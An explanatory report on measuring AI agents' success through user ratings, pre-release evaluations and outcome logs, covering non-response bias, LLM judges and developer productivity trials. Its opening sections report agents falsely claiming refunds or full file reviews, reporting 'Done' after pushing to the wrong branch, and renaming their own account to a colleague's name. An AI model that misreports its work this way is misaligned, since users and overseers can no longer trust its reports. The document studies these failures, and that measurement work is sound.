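# User ratings, pre-deployment evaluations and outcome logs as evidence of how well AI agents perform

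## Agents, tasks and the three kinds of evidence

An AI agent is a language model together with software that lets it call tools and act over many steps. Companies use agents to answer customers, write code, review insurance claims and operate web browsers. Evidence of how often an agent does its job comes mainly from user ratings, evaluations that developers run before release, and logs of what the agent did in live use and what resulted.

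The software around the model, called the harness, supplies the prompts, tools and memory, and can matter as much as the model. *AlphaEval* (Lu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested commercial agents on 94 tasks from seven companies. The model Claude Opus 4.6 scored 64.41 out of 100 in the Claude Code harness and 53.45 in the Codex harness. A score therefore applies to a particular combination of model and harness. *Evaluation and Benchmarking of LLM Agents* (Mohammadi, Li and colleagues, 2025) compares testing a language model to examining an engine, and testing an agent to examining the whole car under various driving conditions.

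### How an agent differs from a chatbot

A chatbot produces text, and a reader can judge most of it by reading it. An agent also changes things, such as by cancelling a booking, editing a file or moving money. A task is one piece of work with a goal, and a run (also called a "trial" or "episode") is one attempt at it. The transcript (also called a "trace" or "trajectory") is the full record of a run, including its messages, tool calls and the tools' replies. The outcome is the state of the world after the run. *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, illustrates the difference between transcript and outcome with a flight-booking agent. The agent may finish by saying "Your flight has been booked", but the outcome is whether a reservation exists in the database.

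What an agent says it did fairly often differs from what the database records. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) examines 9,876 runs on tau2-bench, a public set of simulated customer-service tasks. In one run, the agent told the customer it had processed a $686 refund, but the database had no record of it. Closing messages that claimed an action that never happened appeared in 45% of failed airline runs and 47% of failed retail runs. The share was 3% in telecom, perhaps because the simulated customer there could check the outcome independently. Because most runs succeeded, these false reports appeared in 616 runs overall, or about 6%.

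Coding agents do the same thing with less obvious claims. Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, told agents to review every file in a collection and then checked the transcripts. In 67.9% of 1,140 runs, the agent left at least one file completely unread, even though reading a single line counted as reading the file. In 80.4% of those incomplete runs, the final report either claimed a full review or didn't mention the gap. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026) describes a case that is harder to spot. An agent merged some changes, passed 225 tests, pushed its work and reported "Done". But it had pushed to a branch in the main repository, and the pull request it was supposed to update tracked a different branch in the contributor's own copy.

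An agent's chance of completing a task also depends on the number of steps. If an agent gets each step right with probability p, independently of the other steps, and never repairs a mistake, it completes t steps without error with probability p^t. At 99% per step, that probability is about 90% for ten steps and 37% for a hundred, and it drops below one half at step 69. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) derives from the same formula that small gains in step accuracy allow much longer tasks. For example, raising p from 99% to 99.5% moves the halfway point from 69 steps to 139.

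Real agents break these assumptions in both directions, since they can notice and fix an error but can also build twenty further steps on it. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of agents on long tasks, accepts independent compounding as a null model but says it has not been confirmed as a law. The evidence it reviews suggests that runs either go well or go completely wrong.

*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) traced 95 failed runs of multi-agent systems back to the original error. The error occurred at a median of 18% of the way through the run, and the median gap before the visible failure was another 67% of the run. In 72% of the runs, the transcript contained evidence against the error before the failure, but in most of those runs no agent acted on it. A language model did the tracing. Because the sample contains only failed runs, it can't show how often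 agents catch their mistakes in time.

One run they describe, from a simulated software company, shows how this affects measurement. The agent had to ask a colleague named Alex Turner where to find some code. It renamed its own chat account "Alex Turner", sent the question to somebody else, and then spent 81 turns reporting that it was waiting for a reply. Someone who read only the last message would see an agent waiting for a reply and miss the mistake, which came much earlier in the transcript. The account kept its new name after the run ended.

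### The three sources

A rating is a user's judgement, such as a thumbs-up, a star score or a complaint, given on request or unprompted. A pre-deployment evaluation is a fixed set of tasks, with grading rules, that developers run before release and did not use to tune the agent. The grader is the rule, program, model or person that decides whether a run succeeded. An outcome log continuously records tool calls in live use and links them to the result of each task. Linking them is the laborious part, because a line showing that the agent called a refund tool is weaker proof than a line showing that the money arrived.

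| | Ratings | Pre-deployment evaluation | Outcome log |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the record holds | A score, survey answer or complaint | A verdict on each run, with its transcript | Tool calls and replies, joined to the later state of the case |
| Which tasks | Live tasks whose users respond | Tasks that test designers chose | All live tasks that the logging covers |
| Who supplies it | Users | Developers or outside testers, through graders | Software, with later facts from staff and other systems |
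| When | At the end of a conversation, or some time after | Before release, and again after each change | During every run, then for days or weeks |
| Main costs | Users' time and patience | Building tasks and graders, upkeep, computing for each run | Engineering, storage, privacy protection, matching of records |

A further difference, not shown in the table, is that the designer of a test can write down the right answer in advance. Im (2026) points out in *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* that a benchmark can compare the final database with a stored correct one, while a live service has none. Someone has to establish the outcome of a live case afterwards.

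*Building Customer Support AI Agents at 100M-User Scale* (Gupta, Pacheco and colleagues, 2026) describes how Nubank, a bank with more than 100 million customers, collects all three kinds of evidence on its support agents. After a support chat, the bank asks customers how likely they are to recommend the service. Before release, it tests each new version on real or simulated conversations, which language models grade. In live use, software logs every tool call with its inputs, outputs, delays and errors.

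*Measuring Agents in Production* (2025) examined 20 deployed systems through interviews and found that three quarters had no curated set of test tasks with expected answers. Their developers relied on user feedback, monitoring and live comparisons between versions. The sample is small, but it includes agents used in fields such as insurance and human resources.

### Deciding what counts as success

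Someone has to define success before any of these sources can yield a success rate, and it is best to do so before seeing the results. *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, draft guidance from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), starts with the objectives of an evaluation, then covers running it and analysing the results. But when Lu and colleagues surveyed 27 companies that sell AI products, about a quarter had no explicit criteria for success.

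The definition must specify whose goal counts. Im describes a customer who asks an airline's agent to cancel a reservation that the airline's policy does not allow it to cancel. The agent meets the customer's goal by cancelling it anyway, and the conversation ends politely. The run failed a check of the database but passed when a language model judged it from the conversation. Anthropic reports a different kind of case, in which its model Opus 4.5 found a loophole in a booking policy, got the traveller a better result than the test's designers had planned for, and failed the test as written.

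In its guidance for its own models, Anthropic distinguishes the operators who build products on them from the users of those products. Third parties also have a stake. On an online marketplace, for example, a seller who took no part in the conversation may have to pay for an undeserved refund.

The unit being judged can also vary. It may be a single turn, a whole run, or a whole case, which includes everything that follows from one request. If a customer writes three times about the same refund and gets it on the third attempt, the agent succeeded in only one of three runs, but it resolved the case. Verdicts on turns can also differ from verdicts on runs. *CARE* (2026), which deals with customer-service agents in live use, notes that a run can reach the right outcome and still contain a bad decision.

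The same work counts a proper handoff to human staff as a correct outcome. Nubank's self-service rate, the share of support needs that customers settle without a human, falls with every handoff, including proper ones. Neither choice is wrong, but readers need to know which one a company made to interpret its figure.

Finally, the evidence depends on when it is collected. In *PersonaCUABench* (2026), language models simulate users of agents that operate computers and rate their satisfaction from 1 to 5. On tasks that required an action and that the agent failed, the average rating was 3.55 when the agent delivered its work and 2.39 after the simulated user had checked it. Some outcomes take far longer to appear. *Measuring Agents in Production* mentions AI agents used in insurance whose errors are discovered only through financial losses or delayed approvals for patients.

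In an invented example, an online shop runs a support agent that handles 100,000 refund cases a month. A case covers everything that follows from one customer's request about one order, however many conversations it takes. The shop checks each case thirty days after the request and counts it as resolved if the customer has received exactly the refund the shop's policy allows, or a correct refusal if it allows none, and if staff did not have to repair anything the agent did. A handoff that the policy requires also counts if the customer then gets the right result.

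By this standard, the agent truly resolves 80,000 cases a month and fails in 20,000, a success rate of 80%. That rate is an assumption of the example, and a real shop would have to estimate its own. A different definition of success would also give a different rate for the same agent. For example, if the shop counted cases as soon as the closing message was sent, without waiting thirty days, it could count a refund that the agent announced but never sent as a success.

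### Terms for judging a measure

The shop cannot investigate 100,000 cases a month by hand, so it will use a proxy, which is a quantity that is easy to record and stands in for the outcome of interest. The proxy might be the share of customers who do not write again within a week.

A measure has construct validity if it captures what it is supposed to measure. *Measurement Without Validity* (Caban, 2026) treats this as the basic test of any evaluation. The shop's proxy has a problem here because customers stop writing when they give up as well as when their refund arrives.

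A pre-release score has predictive validity to the extent that it predicts results in live use. If a new version of the refund agent passes more test cases than the old one and then also resolves more live cases, the test was a good guide to choosing between them. *Measuring what Matters* (2025), which applies these ideas to language-model benchmarks, groups predictive validity with ecological validity, the relevance of a test to real settings.

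Selection bias is error that arises because the cases someone observes differ from the cases that matter. If the shop's manager reads only the cases that led to complaints, nearly all of them will be failures, and the agent will look very unreliable even though it resolves four cases in five. Reading more complaints would not correct the error, because nearly all of those cases would be failures too.

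An LLM judge is a large language model (LLM) used as a grader. The shop could give one the refund policy and a transcript and ask for a pass or a fail. This is cheap enough to do for thousands of cases, but the verdict can be based only on what the judge receives, and the transcript would not show that a payment bounced two days later.

An audit is a careful check of the true outcome on a random sample of live runs. For the shop, staff would choose a few hundred refund cases at random, look up the payment records, and contact the customer when the records are unclear. Choosing at random avoids the selection bias that staff would introduce by picking the cases that look interesting.

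An A/B test randomly assigns live tasks or users to one of two versions of an agent and compares the results. The shop might send half of its new refund cases to the current agent and half to a candidate replacement over the same weeks. Because the split is random, one version can get easier cases only by luck. The split need not be equal. Gupta and colleagues started each new version of Nubank's card-delivery agent on 1% of traffic and raised the share later. *From Offline Proxies to Online Decisions* (2026) lists the drawbacks of such tests, which use up traffic, take days to produce a result, and compete for a limited number of slots. The test also needs a measure of success. If the shop compares only thumbs-up ratings, it will find out which version customers like better but may not learn which one pays the right refunds.

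## Asking users for ratings and correcting for who answers

Most users never rate an agent, and those who do may have had better or worse results than the rest. How closely their ratings match all users' experience depends on what the company asks, when it asks and whom it asks.

### What to ask

A thumbs-up or thumbs-down button takes one click and gives a percentage that is easy to track, but the click doesn't show what the user was judging. A customer asking for a refund may click thumbs-down because the shop refused it, because the agent was slow, or because the agent looked up the wrong order. A five-star scale can register smaller differences between two versions of an agent, but users disagree about what three stars mean, and someone has to choose a cut-off to turn the stars into a success rate.

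Free-text comments can reveal problems that developers had not thought of. In one guide, Anthropic lists this among the main strengths of user feedback but warns that users rarely explain why something failed. In *Feedback by Design*, Sharma, Zhang and colleagues (2026) quote typical comments to ChatGPT such as "wrong" and "The flow is not natural". Several of the 16 people they interviewed knew an answer was bad but struggled to say why. The researchers then built a chat interface with six aids for giving feedback, and 20 participants gave more frequent and more useful feedback with it than with ordinary ChatGPT.

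The best question for measuring a success rate is usually a factual one, such as "Have you received your refund?", with "not yet" as a possible answer. It is close to the shop's own definition of a resolved case, and the customer can look up the answer. However, the customer may not know the shop's policy and could answer "yes" after an overpayment or "no" after a correct refusal. A text box under the question is easy to add and helps staff identify these cases.

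Companies can also look for opinions in the messages users already send. Nam, Salawa and Chandra (2025), in *Reading Between the Lines*, had a language model classify the mood of developers' messages to a coding assistant inside Google. It found a positive or negative mood in about 8% of turns, while developers had given a thumbs up or down on 0.6%. The model's label matched that of two human readers in 75% of the turns they checked. This method captures opinions on more turns, but it has its own selection problem, because a user whose problem is solved often has no reason to write again. Negative messages outnumbered positive ones by about seven to one.

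### When to ask

A company can ask for a rating after each stretch of the agent's work, when the user remembers it well and a low score can be traced to a particular part of the transcript. Chen, Malhotra and colleagues (2026), in *How can we assess human-agent interactions?*, did this on a coding platform and got ratings for about 5% of sessions. But the user may not yet know how things turned out. For example, a customer who has been promised a refund would be rating the agent before knowing whether the refund will arrive.

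Asking at the end of each case gives the shop one answer per case, the unit it wants to count. But the software has to detect when a case has ended. If it shows the question only when the customer closes the chat properly, customers who gave up halfway never see it.

A message sent some days later also reaches those customers, and by then the money has either arrived or not. In *PersonaCUABench*, simulated users rated failed tasks lower once they had checked the work, which illustrates how an early question can miss failures. The drawback of waiting is that people forget details and ignore emails. For the refund agent, a thumbs-up or thumbs-down rating in the chat can help find bad turns, and a question about the refund a week or two later can help estimate the success rate.

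### Whom to ask

A permanent feedback button collects ratings from users who choose to give them. It is cheap, always available, and lets an angry customer report a serious fault. If the company instead shows a question to every user and most dismiss it, the ratings still come from volunteers, and the company has interrupted everyone else.

Recent response rates for AI products are low. In Nam and colleagues' data, about 2% of conversations had a thumbs rating, even after developers with ten or fewer requests were excluded. Sharma and colleagues cite a collection of about a million ChatGPT conversations in which just under 4% contained any feedback. These figures count different things, so they can't be used to rank the products. An earlier paper, *Scalable Online Survey Framework* (2019), describes a survey inside an online product with a response rate of around 0.6%. Both the response rate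 and the answers differed between groups of users, and the sampling favoured active users because they were more likely to be there to see the survey.

The third option is to draw a random sample of cases and try hard to get a rating for each. This yields far fewer ratings, but the company knows whom it asked and who didn't answer.

### How silence distorts the average

Let Y be 1 if a case succeeded and 0 if it failed, and let p be the probability that the customer rates it. Write E for the average over all cases. Out of N cases, about N × E[p] produce a rating. About N × E[pY] of those ratings come from successes, because pY is zero for every failure. If all raters report the result correctly, the success rate among raters is therefore

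E[pY] / E[p].

The true success rate is E[Y]. Subtracting it gives the error:

E[pY] / E[p] − E[Y] = (E[pY] − E[p]E[Y]) / E[p] = Cov(p, Y) / E[p].

The covariance, Cov(p, Y), is positive if customers with good results are more likely to rate, negative if they are less likely to, and zero if the result makes no difference. The average among raters matches the average among all customers only when the covariance is zero.

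The refund agent resolves 80,000 of its 100,000 monthly cases. In one scenario, angry customers are keen to complain, and in another, frustrated customers leave without complaining.

| | Angry customers complain | Frustrated customers leave |
|---|---|---|
| Ratings from 80,000 resolved cases | 3%, or 2,400 | 4%, or 3,200 |
| Ratings from 20,000 failed cases | 9%, or 1,800 | 1%, or 200 |
| Cov(p, Y) | −0.0096 | +0.0048 |
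| E[p] | 0.042 | 0.034 |
| Success rate among raters | 57% | 94% |
| Error | −23 points | +14 points |

The agent is the same in both columns, and every rater tells the truth. A manager might withdraw the agent after seeing 57%, or stop checking it after seeing 94%.

There is evidence for both kinds of behaviour. The mostly negative messages at Google fit the first. For the second, people told Sharma and colleagues in interviews that when the chatbot failed, they restarted the conversation, switched to another tool or finished the job themselves. Some of the less experienced users hadn't known they could give feedback. Nam and colleagues also found that developers who stopped using the assistant tended to write more negative messages in the weeks before, though the correlation was weak (0.15). A company can't tell the direction of the error without looking at its own users.

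### Why more ratings of the same kind do not help

If the shop makes its rating button bigger and every customer becomes twice as likely to use it, 6% of resolved cases and 18% of failed ones get a rating. The success rate among raters is still 57%, because the ratio between the two response rates is still one to three. The covariance and the average response rate have both doubled, so the error is unchanged.

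The usual margin of error does not reflect this. With 4,200 ratings, the textbook 95% margin is about 1.5 points either side of 57%, while the true figure is 80%. Measured by expected squared error, these ratings are about as accurate as a random sample of three cases. The 3,400 ratings in the other column are about as accurate as a random sample of eight.

Surveys of Covid vaccination in the United States had a similar problem, and their errors could be measured against official counts. In *Unrepresentative Big Surveys Significantly Overestimate US Vaccine Uptake*, Bradley, Kuriwaki and colleagues (2021) examined a survey of Facebook users with about 250,000 responses a week. By May 2021 its estimate was 17 percentage points too high, and they estimated that its April data were less informative than a random sample of ten people. A panel with about 1,000 responses per round, recruited by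 post from a random sample of addresses, was off by about 4 points.

The error is the product of three factors: the correlation between whether people answer and what their answer would be, the square root of (N − n)/n for n responses from N people, and the standard deviation of the answer. This is the covariance formula in another form. Even a small correlation can cause a large error. In the example where frustrated customers leave, a correlation of only about 0.07 between rating a case and having it resolved moves the result by 14 points.

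A larger population makes the false confidence worse. *The Persistent Non-Response Bias in a Sample-Matched Poll* (2026), on polling for the 2024 US presidential election, describes the law of large populations. If the correlation stays fixed, the error relative to that of a random sample of the same size grows with the square root of the population. If the shop had ten times as many customers with the same habits, the first estimate would still be 23 points too low, but its textbook margin of error would shrink to half a point.

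Volunteer ratings can still be useful for comparing versions, as long as rating habits stay the same. If the true success rate rose from 80% to 85% and failed cases remained three times as likely to get a rating, the success rate among rated cases would rise from 57% to 65%, which is the right direction but exaggerates the improvement. However, rating habits may change along with the product. If a new layout hid the button so that only 6% of failed cases got a rating instead of 9%, the success rate among rated cases would rise from 57% to 67% with no improvement in the agent. Bradley and colleagues found that the big surveys also overstated the growth in vaccination, so changes over time are not necessarily more reliable than levels.

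### Random samples and follow-up

Asking customers at random removes one source of bias, because they no longer affect whether they are asked, but they still choose whether to answer. Suppose the shop picks 1,000 closed cases at random, of which 800 were resolved, and emails the customers. If 30% of customers with resolved cases reply and 15% of the others do, the shop gets 240 good ratings and 30 bad ones, a success rate of 89%. That is closer than 94% to the true rate of 80%, but still about 9 points too high.

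The shop can then follow up with some of the silent customers. There are 730, too many to phone, so it draws 100 at random and keeps trying until each one answers. About 77 of those cases should be resolved. Each of the 100 stands for 7.3 silent customers, so the estimate for all customers is 27% × 89% + 73% × 77%, or 80%. The margin of error is about 6 points either way, much wider than with thousands of thumbs ratings, but the estimate is no longer biased by who chose to answer.

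In practice, some people won't answer the phone. If staff reached only 60 of the 100, and 50 of those had resolved cases, the estimate would be 85%. The more of the subsample staff reach, the more the error shrinks, so it is better to draw a sample of 100 people and follow up thoroughly than to send 1,000 people one more reminder.

Reluctant people who are pressed to respond may give careless answers. *When do nonresponse follow-ups improve or reduce data quality?* reviews 44 articles on recruitment effort and answer quality, and treats as an open question whether the people who are hardest to recruit generally give the least accurate answers. Carelessness should be less of a problem when the question is whether money arrived than when it asks for a considered opinion.

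### When weighting works and when it fails

Weighting is cheaper because it uses ratings the company already has. The company weights each rating by the inverse of the probability of getting it, so a rating from a group with a 2% response rate counts for 50 cases.

Suppose only order size affects whether customers rate. The shop resolves 90% of its 60,000 small orders and 65% of its 40,000 large ones. Customers rate 2% of the small orders and 6% of the large ones. The raw success rate among raters is 73%, because large orders, which are harder to resolve, are over-represented. Weighting each rated small order by 50 and each rated large one by about 17 restores the true rate of 80%. The weighting works because raters and non-raters with orders of the same size have the same success rate.

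In the earlier example, customers rate 3% of resolved cases and 9% of failed ones, whatever the order size. The ratings show a 75% success rate for small orders, when the true rate is 90%, and 38% for large orders, when the true rate is 65%. Weighting the two groups to their true sizes gives 60%, hardly better than the unweighted 57%. The weighting doesn't fix the bias because whether customers respond depends on the result, which the shop doesn't know for those who don't respond. To weight correctly, the shop would need separate response rates for resolved and failed cases, but if it knew which cases had failed, it wouldn't need the ratings.

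Weighting by more variables doesn't necessarily solve this. Bradley and colleagues also examined the US Census Bureau's household survey, which was weighted by age, sex, education and race but still overestimated vaccination rates by 14 percentage points.

Statisticians have models for cases where whether people respond depends on the answer they would give, but these models need information beyond the answers themselves. *Correcting for Nonignorable Nonresponse Bias in Ordinal Observational Survey Data* (2026) uses a proxy for each person's willingness to respond. In its example from a US election survey, the proxy is how respondents rated the interview. The shop might try the number of reminders a customer needed before answering. The correction would then depend on whether people who answered the third reminder resemble those who never answered, which the ratings alone can't show.

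Some easier checks can at least reveal a problem. *Tests for evaluating nonresponse bias in surveys*, from Statistics Canada, describes comparing respondents with non-respondents on facts known for both, and early respondents with late ones. For every case, the shop knows the order value, the length of the chat and whether the agent called the refund tool. Large differences between raters and non-raters on these facts would suggest that the ratings may be biased, but small differences would be only weak evidence against bias, because the groups could still differ in whether the refund arrived.

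A company can also calculate the lowest and highest success rates consistent with its ratings. With 2,400 good ratings, 1,800 bad ones and 95,800 silent customers, the true success rate could be anything from 2.4% to 98.2%. Narrowing that range takes either an assumption about the silent customers or some data from them. *Worst Case Resistance Testing* (2023), which tests its methods on a customer-satisfaction survey, takes the stricter view that this kind of bias can't be corrected without data from non-respondents. That seems right for a decision that matters, and phoning a hundred silent customers is a reasonable amount of work.

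### What online marketplaces show

Online shops and marketplaces have collected ratings for much longer than AI companies. *The Extreme Distribution of Online Reviews* (2019) gathered more than 280 million reviews from 25 platforms and found a common pattern of many top scores, few middling ones and some at the bottom. The pattern's strength depended on how selective a platform's customers were about what they reviewed. It arises partly because people mostly buy things they expect to like, and partly because buyers with strong feelings are more likely to write reviews.

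Both effects probably carry over to agents. Customers who dislike bots ask for a human straight away and never rate the agent, and those who get a routine, correct refund have little reason to leave a rating. An average of 3.5 stars may then match hardly any customer's experience, so the shop should look at the whole distribution of ratings.

Ratings can also drift upwards without users becoming happier. Filippas, Horton and Golden (2020) studied a large online marketplace where employers hire freelancers in *Reputation Inflation*. The share of contracts with a perfect five-star rating rose from 33% to 85% in six years. The researchers trained a model to predict stars from the written comments of an early period, then applied it to later comments to separate better work from more lenient rating. By this estimate, more than half of the rise was inflation. Employers who called the work "terrible"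 gave it 1.4 stars on average in 2008 and 2.4 stars in 2015.

Non-response can't be the main explanation, since about 82% of employers left feedback. Employers were reluctant to hurt freelancers. Of those who said privately that they would definitely not hire the freelancer again, 28% gave four or more stars in public. Private scores had been falling while public ones rose. When the platform began publishing averages of the private scores, in batches that hid who had given each one, the private scores started rising too, although the tone of written comments changed little. Fear of retaliation doesn't explain this rise well, because freelancers couldn't tell who had given them low scores.

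This part of the marketplace evidence should apply only weakly to a refund agent, because the agent has no career to damage and the shop doesn't publish its scores. Customers might still feel the pressure if they think their rating will count against a human employee, for example after a handoff. But that is a guess, because the study covers only human workers.

A rising score for an AI product is also ambiguous for other reasons. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) reports that the share of thumbs-up among ratings of Anthropic's Claude rose from 73% in December 2024 to 84% in October 2025, in samples of about 43,000 rated interactions a month. The models may have improved, but users chose whether to leave a rating, and software development came to make up a smaller share of the rated interactions. Comparing ratings with written comments, as Filippas and colleagues did,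 would help here too. If the refund agent's stars go up while customers' comments stay as annoyed as before, the shop should first suspect that customers are giving more stars for the same service.

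## Whether ratings track finished work

Even if every customer rated the refund agent, the ratings would measure its success only if customers with resolved cases gave better ratings than customers with failed ones. Let a be the share of resolved cases that get a thumbs-up, b the share of failed cases that get one, and s the agent's success rate. The overall share of thumbs-up is then

s × a + (1 − s) × b = b + s × (a − b).

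A change in the success rate therefore changes the thumbs-up share by only a − b times as much. If a and b are equal, ratings contain no information about success. Suppose 90% of customers with resolved cases give a thumbs-up (a), and so do 60% of customers with failed cases (b), because the agent was polite and promised them money. When the agent resolves 80% of cases, the shop sees 84% thumbs-up. If the success rate drops to 70%, which means 10,000 more failed cases a month, the thumbs-up share falls only to 81%. If the success rate stays at 80% but a new version words its promises more warmly, so that 80% of customers with failed cases approve, the share rises to 88% although the agent resolves no more cases.

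Researchers can measure how closely ratings track finished work if they have both the ratings and a separate record of the result. They have done this for customer-service agents, and have made similar comparisons for programmers' estimates of time saved and advice from a chatbot.

### Satisfying conversations with failed tasks

*GAUGE* (Bodhwani, Tran and Wei, 2026), a paper from Amazon, examined a cheap way to choose between versions of an agent. One language model plays the customer, another scores the conversations, and the company releases the version with the higher score. Developers often check such scores against human satisfaction, so the researchers tested whether satisfaction itself matches task success. They used the retail and airline tasks from tau2-bench, where the main test of success is the final state of the database. In retail, a language model also checks part of the result,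 but this check changed only about 4.5% of the verdicts.

Three people each rated the same 150 conversations from 1 to 7. They saw only the messages a customer would see, and didn't know which version of the agent they were rating or whether it had succeeded. They agreed closely, and together they rated 40 conversations as satisfying, with a score of 5 or more. The agent had failed the task in 23 of those 40 (57.5%), compared with 86 of all 150 (57.3%). The panel's satisfaction therefore didn't help predict whether the agent had done the job. The panel was satisfied with 17 of the 64 successes and 23 of the 86 failures, so a and b in the formula above are both about 27%.

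The panel also rated tone, clarity, perceived helpfulness and whether they would come back, but these ratings tracked finished work no better. Of the conversations rated highly for helpfulness, 63% had failed. Answers to the five questions tended to rise and fall together, so they probably reflect one general impression of how pleasant the conversation was.

In one retail run, a customer asked the agent to change all his pending T-shirt orders to a purple, small, v-neck shirt in polyester. The agent said it had completed "both modifications", and the customer ended the conversation satisfied. The panel gave it 5.5 out of 7. But the agent had left one pending order unchanged, and nobody could have learned this from the messages alone.

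The 57.5% figure may not hold for agents that companies release. The panel's conversations appear to come from 12 versions of an agent built on one model, Claude Sonnet 4.5. The researchers had deliberately impaired four of the versions, for example by limiting the length of their messages. One impaired version had to stop after six steps and failed all 60 of its tasks, yet the panel gave its conversations an average rating of 4.6, the second highest of the 12. Each message looked helpful, but the agent ran out of steps before it could finish. Few companies would release an agent like this, so a sample with many such runs could make ratings look less informative than they usually are. The researchers also chose the mix of failures and successes in the sample, so its failure rate doesn't show how often agents fail in general.

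The satisfied group is also small, at 40 conversations. The 95% confidence interval around 57.5% runs from about 42% to 71%, so satisfaction could be a moderately useful sign of success, or even a sign of failure.

More importantly, a language model played the customers, and a separate panel rated the service, with instructions to judge "the feeling of being served, not the mechanics". A real customer knows what he wanted and will eventually see which shirts arrive. The panel could give only first impressions and had no way to check the result, which is close to the worst case for ratings. The case is still relevant, because a company that asks for a star rating as the chat ends puts its real customers in much the same position.

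In a larger part of the study, a language model imitated an ordinary shopper and rated about 3,700 conversations from 25 agents, again seeing only the visible messages. The results suggest that impressions carry a little information about whether an agent completed its task. Agents failed in 32.7% of the conversations the simulated shopper found satisfying, compared with 40.2% of all conversations. But agents with nearly the same average rating could have very different completion rates. One built on Qwen3-32B averaged 5.60 out of 7 and completed 37% of its tasks, while one built on DeepSeek-V3.2 averaged 5.62 and completed 78%.

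Ratings also varied with the customer's personality. In the tests with the 12 versions, the simulated customers included an anxious type and a sceptical bargainer. Agents succeeded with 38% of each type, but the imitation shopper's average ratings for the two differed by 1.2 points. A company's ratings could therefore change if its customers became more anxious, even if the agent's work stayed the same.

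### Judges that can read the tool calls

Bodhwani and colleagues also tested a language-model judge that had more information. It read the whole transcript, including the tool calls and the customer's goal, and was told to put company policy and the result ahead of politeness. It approved 1,460 runs by the 25 agents. Of these, 292 (20%) had failed, compared with 40.2% of all runs.

The extra evidence probably explains much of the improvement over the imitation shopper, but the two judges also had different instructions, so the experiment can't separate the two causes. The improvement was much smaller on the panel's 150 conversations. Of the 63 runs the judge approved there, 30 (48%) had failed, compared with 57% overall. The judge could read the tool calls, but it still gave full marks to the T-shirt run, in which the agent got 12 of 13 calls right and left one out.

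Ranking the agents by the judge's average score gave nearly the same order as ranking them by verified success, with a rank correlation of 0.94 (1 would be a perfect match). A judge that makes many mistakes on single runs can still rank agents well, because averaging about 150 runs per agent cancels out many of the mistakes. The agents' success rates also ranged from 28% to 87%, and a judge doesn't have to be very good to tell such different agents apart. Replacing the model that played the customers with one from another company hardly changed the correlation.

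The ranking was much less reliable for agents of similar quality. In 87 pairs, the success rates were less than 10 percentage points apart, and the judge preferred the worse agent in 27 of them (31%, compared with 50% for random guessing). For pairs further apart, the error rate was below 1%. This matters because a company deciding on a release usually compares a new version with a slightly older one, and the difference is likely to be small.

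The 31% is uncertain, with a range of about 12% to 50%. Some of the apparent mistakes may also come from the benchmark, because most agents' success rates have a standard error of 3 or 4 points. When two agents are 5 points apart, the one with the lower measured rate may actually be better.

Averaging the scores of four judges did not change the number of close pairs judged wrongly, because the judges tended to make the same mistakes. Leaving a pair undecided when the difference in scores was small enough to be chance cut the error rate to about 15% on the remaining pairs, but it left more than half of the close pairs without a verdict. A company with an undecided pair would need more runs with a verified result, or could choose between the two versions on cost.

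The judges also favoured agents built on models from their own company. Claude Opus 4.8 generally gave higher scores than GPT-5.5, and the difference was 0.75 points larger for agents built on Claude models than for other agents. This had little effect on the overall ranking but could easily push an agent over a fixed pass mark. A pass mark is safer when the judge and the agent's model come from different companies.

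The researchers also recorded whether each conversation ended normally, which is free to check. This identified the deliberately impaired versions about as well as the paid judge did, because those versions tended to break off in the middle. But among the 25 ordinary agents, it would have missed 96.5% of failed runs, because those runs ended normally.

### Programmers' estimates of time saved

How accurately programmers rate an AI tool depends on what they have to judge. They can inspect the finished code and usually know how to judge it, which could make their ratings more accurate than those of customers who can't see a shop's database.

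*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial run at METR, an organisation that tests the abilities of AI models. Sixteen developers worked on 246 real tasks in large open-source projects they had contributed to for an average of five years. For nearly all the tasks, a simulated coin flip decided whether the developer could use AI. When they could, they mostly used Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI, with Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet. They reported how long each task took, including time spent on changes after another developer had reviewed the code.

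Before starting, the developers expected AI to shorten their tasks by 24%, and afterwards they believed it had shortened them by 20%. But tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39% longer. Experts were even further off than the developers, with those in economics predicting that AI would cut the time by 39% and those in machine learning predicting 38%.

The developers' forecasts of how long each task would take had a correlation of about 0.6 with the actual times, so the developers could tell long tasks from short ones. But they misjudged the difference that AI made. To see that difference directly, a developer would have to do the same task twice, once with AI and once without, and forget the first attempt before starting the second. Ratings of whether an agent saved time have the same problem however skilled the user is, unlike ratings of whether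 the code works.

Screen recordings suggest one reason developers misjudged their speed. With AI, they spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking for information, and more of it writing prompts, waiting, and checking the AI's output. Some said this took less effort. If the work felt easier, their good opinion of the tools may have been right about effort, even though it was wrong about speed. But the researchers found no clear evidence on whether developers accepted slower work because it was easier.

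The trial's measurement of AI's usefulness is now mainly of historical interest. It tested early-2025 tools with a few people who knew their projects unusually well, and Becker and colleagues warned at the time that results could differ with newer tools or less familiar projects.

METR (2026) published a follow-up in February, with data from 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. Among the ten developers who returned from the first trial, tasks took 18% less time with AI (interval from 38% less to 9% more). Among the 47 new developers, tasks took 4% less time (interval from 15% less to 9% more). Both estimates suggest a speedup, but both intervals include no effect.

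The true speedup was probably larger. Many developers refused to join because they didn't want to do half their work without AI. Of those who did join, 30% to 50% said they had kept some tasks out of the study for the same reason. One avoided tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would otherwise take 20. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably put more people off. Random assignment couldn't correct for these omissions, because they happened before tasks were assigned. Voluntary ratings have a similar problem, but here the missing cases were probably those where AI helped most.

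Timing the work had also become harder. Some developers started an agent on one task and worked on another while they waited, so they couldn't easily say how long either had taken. METR concluded that developers were probably faster with AI in early 2026 than a year before, but that its data were only very weak evidence of how much faster.

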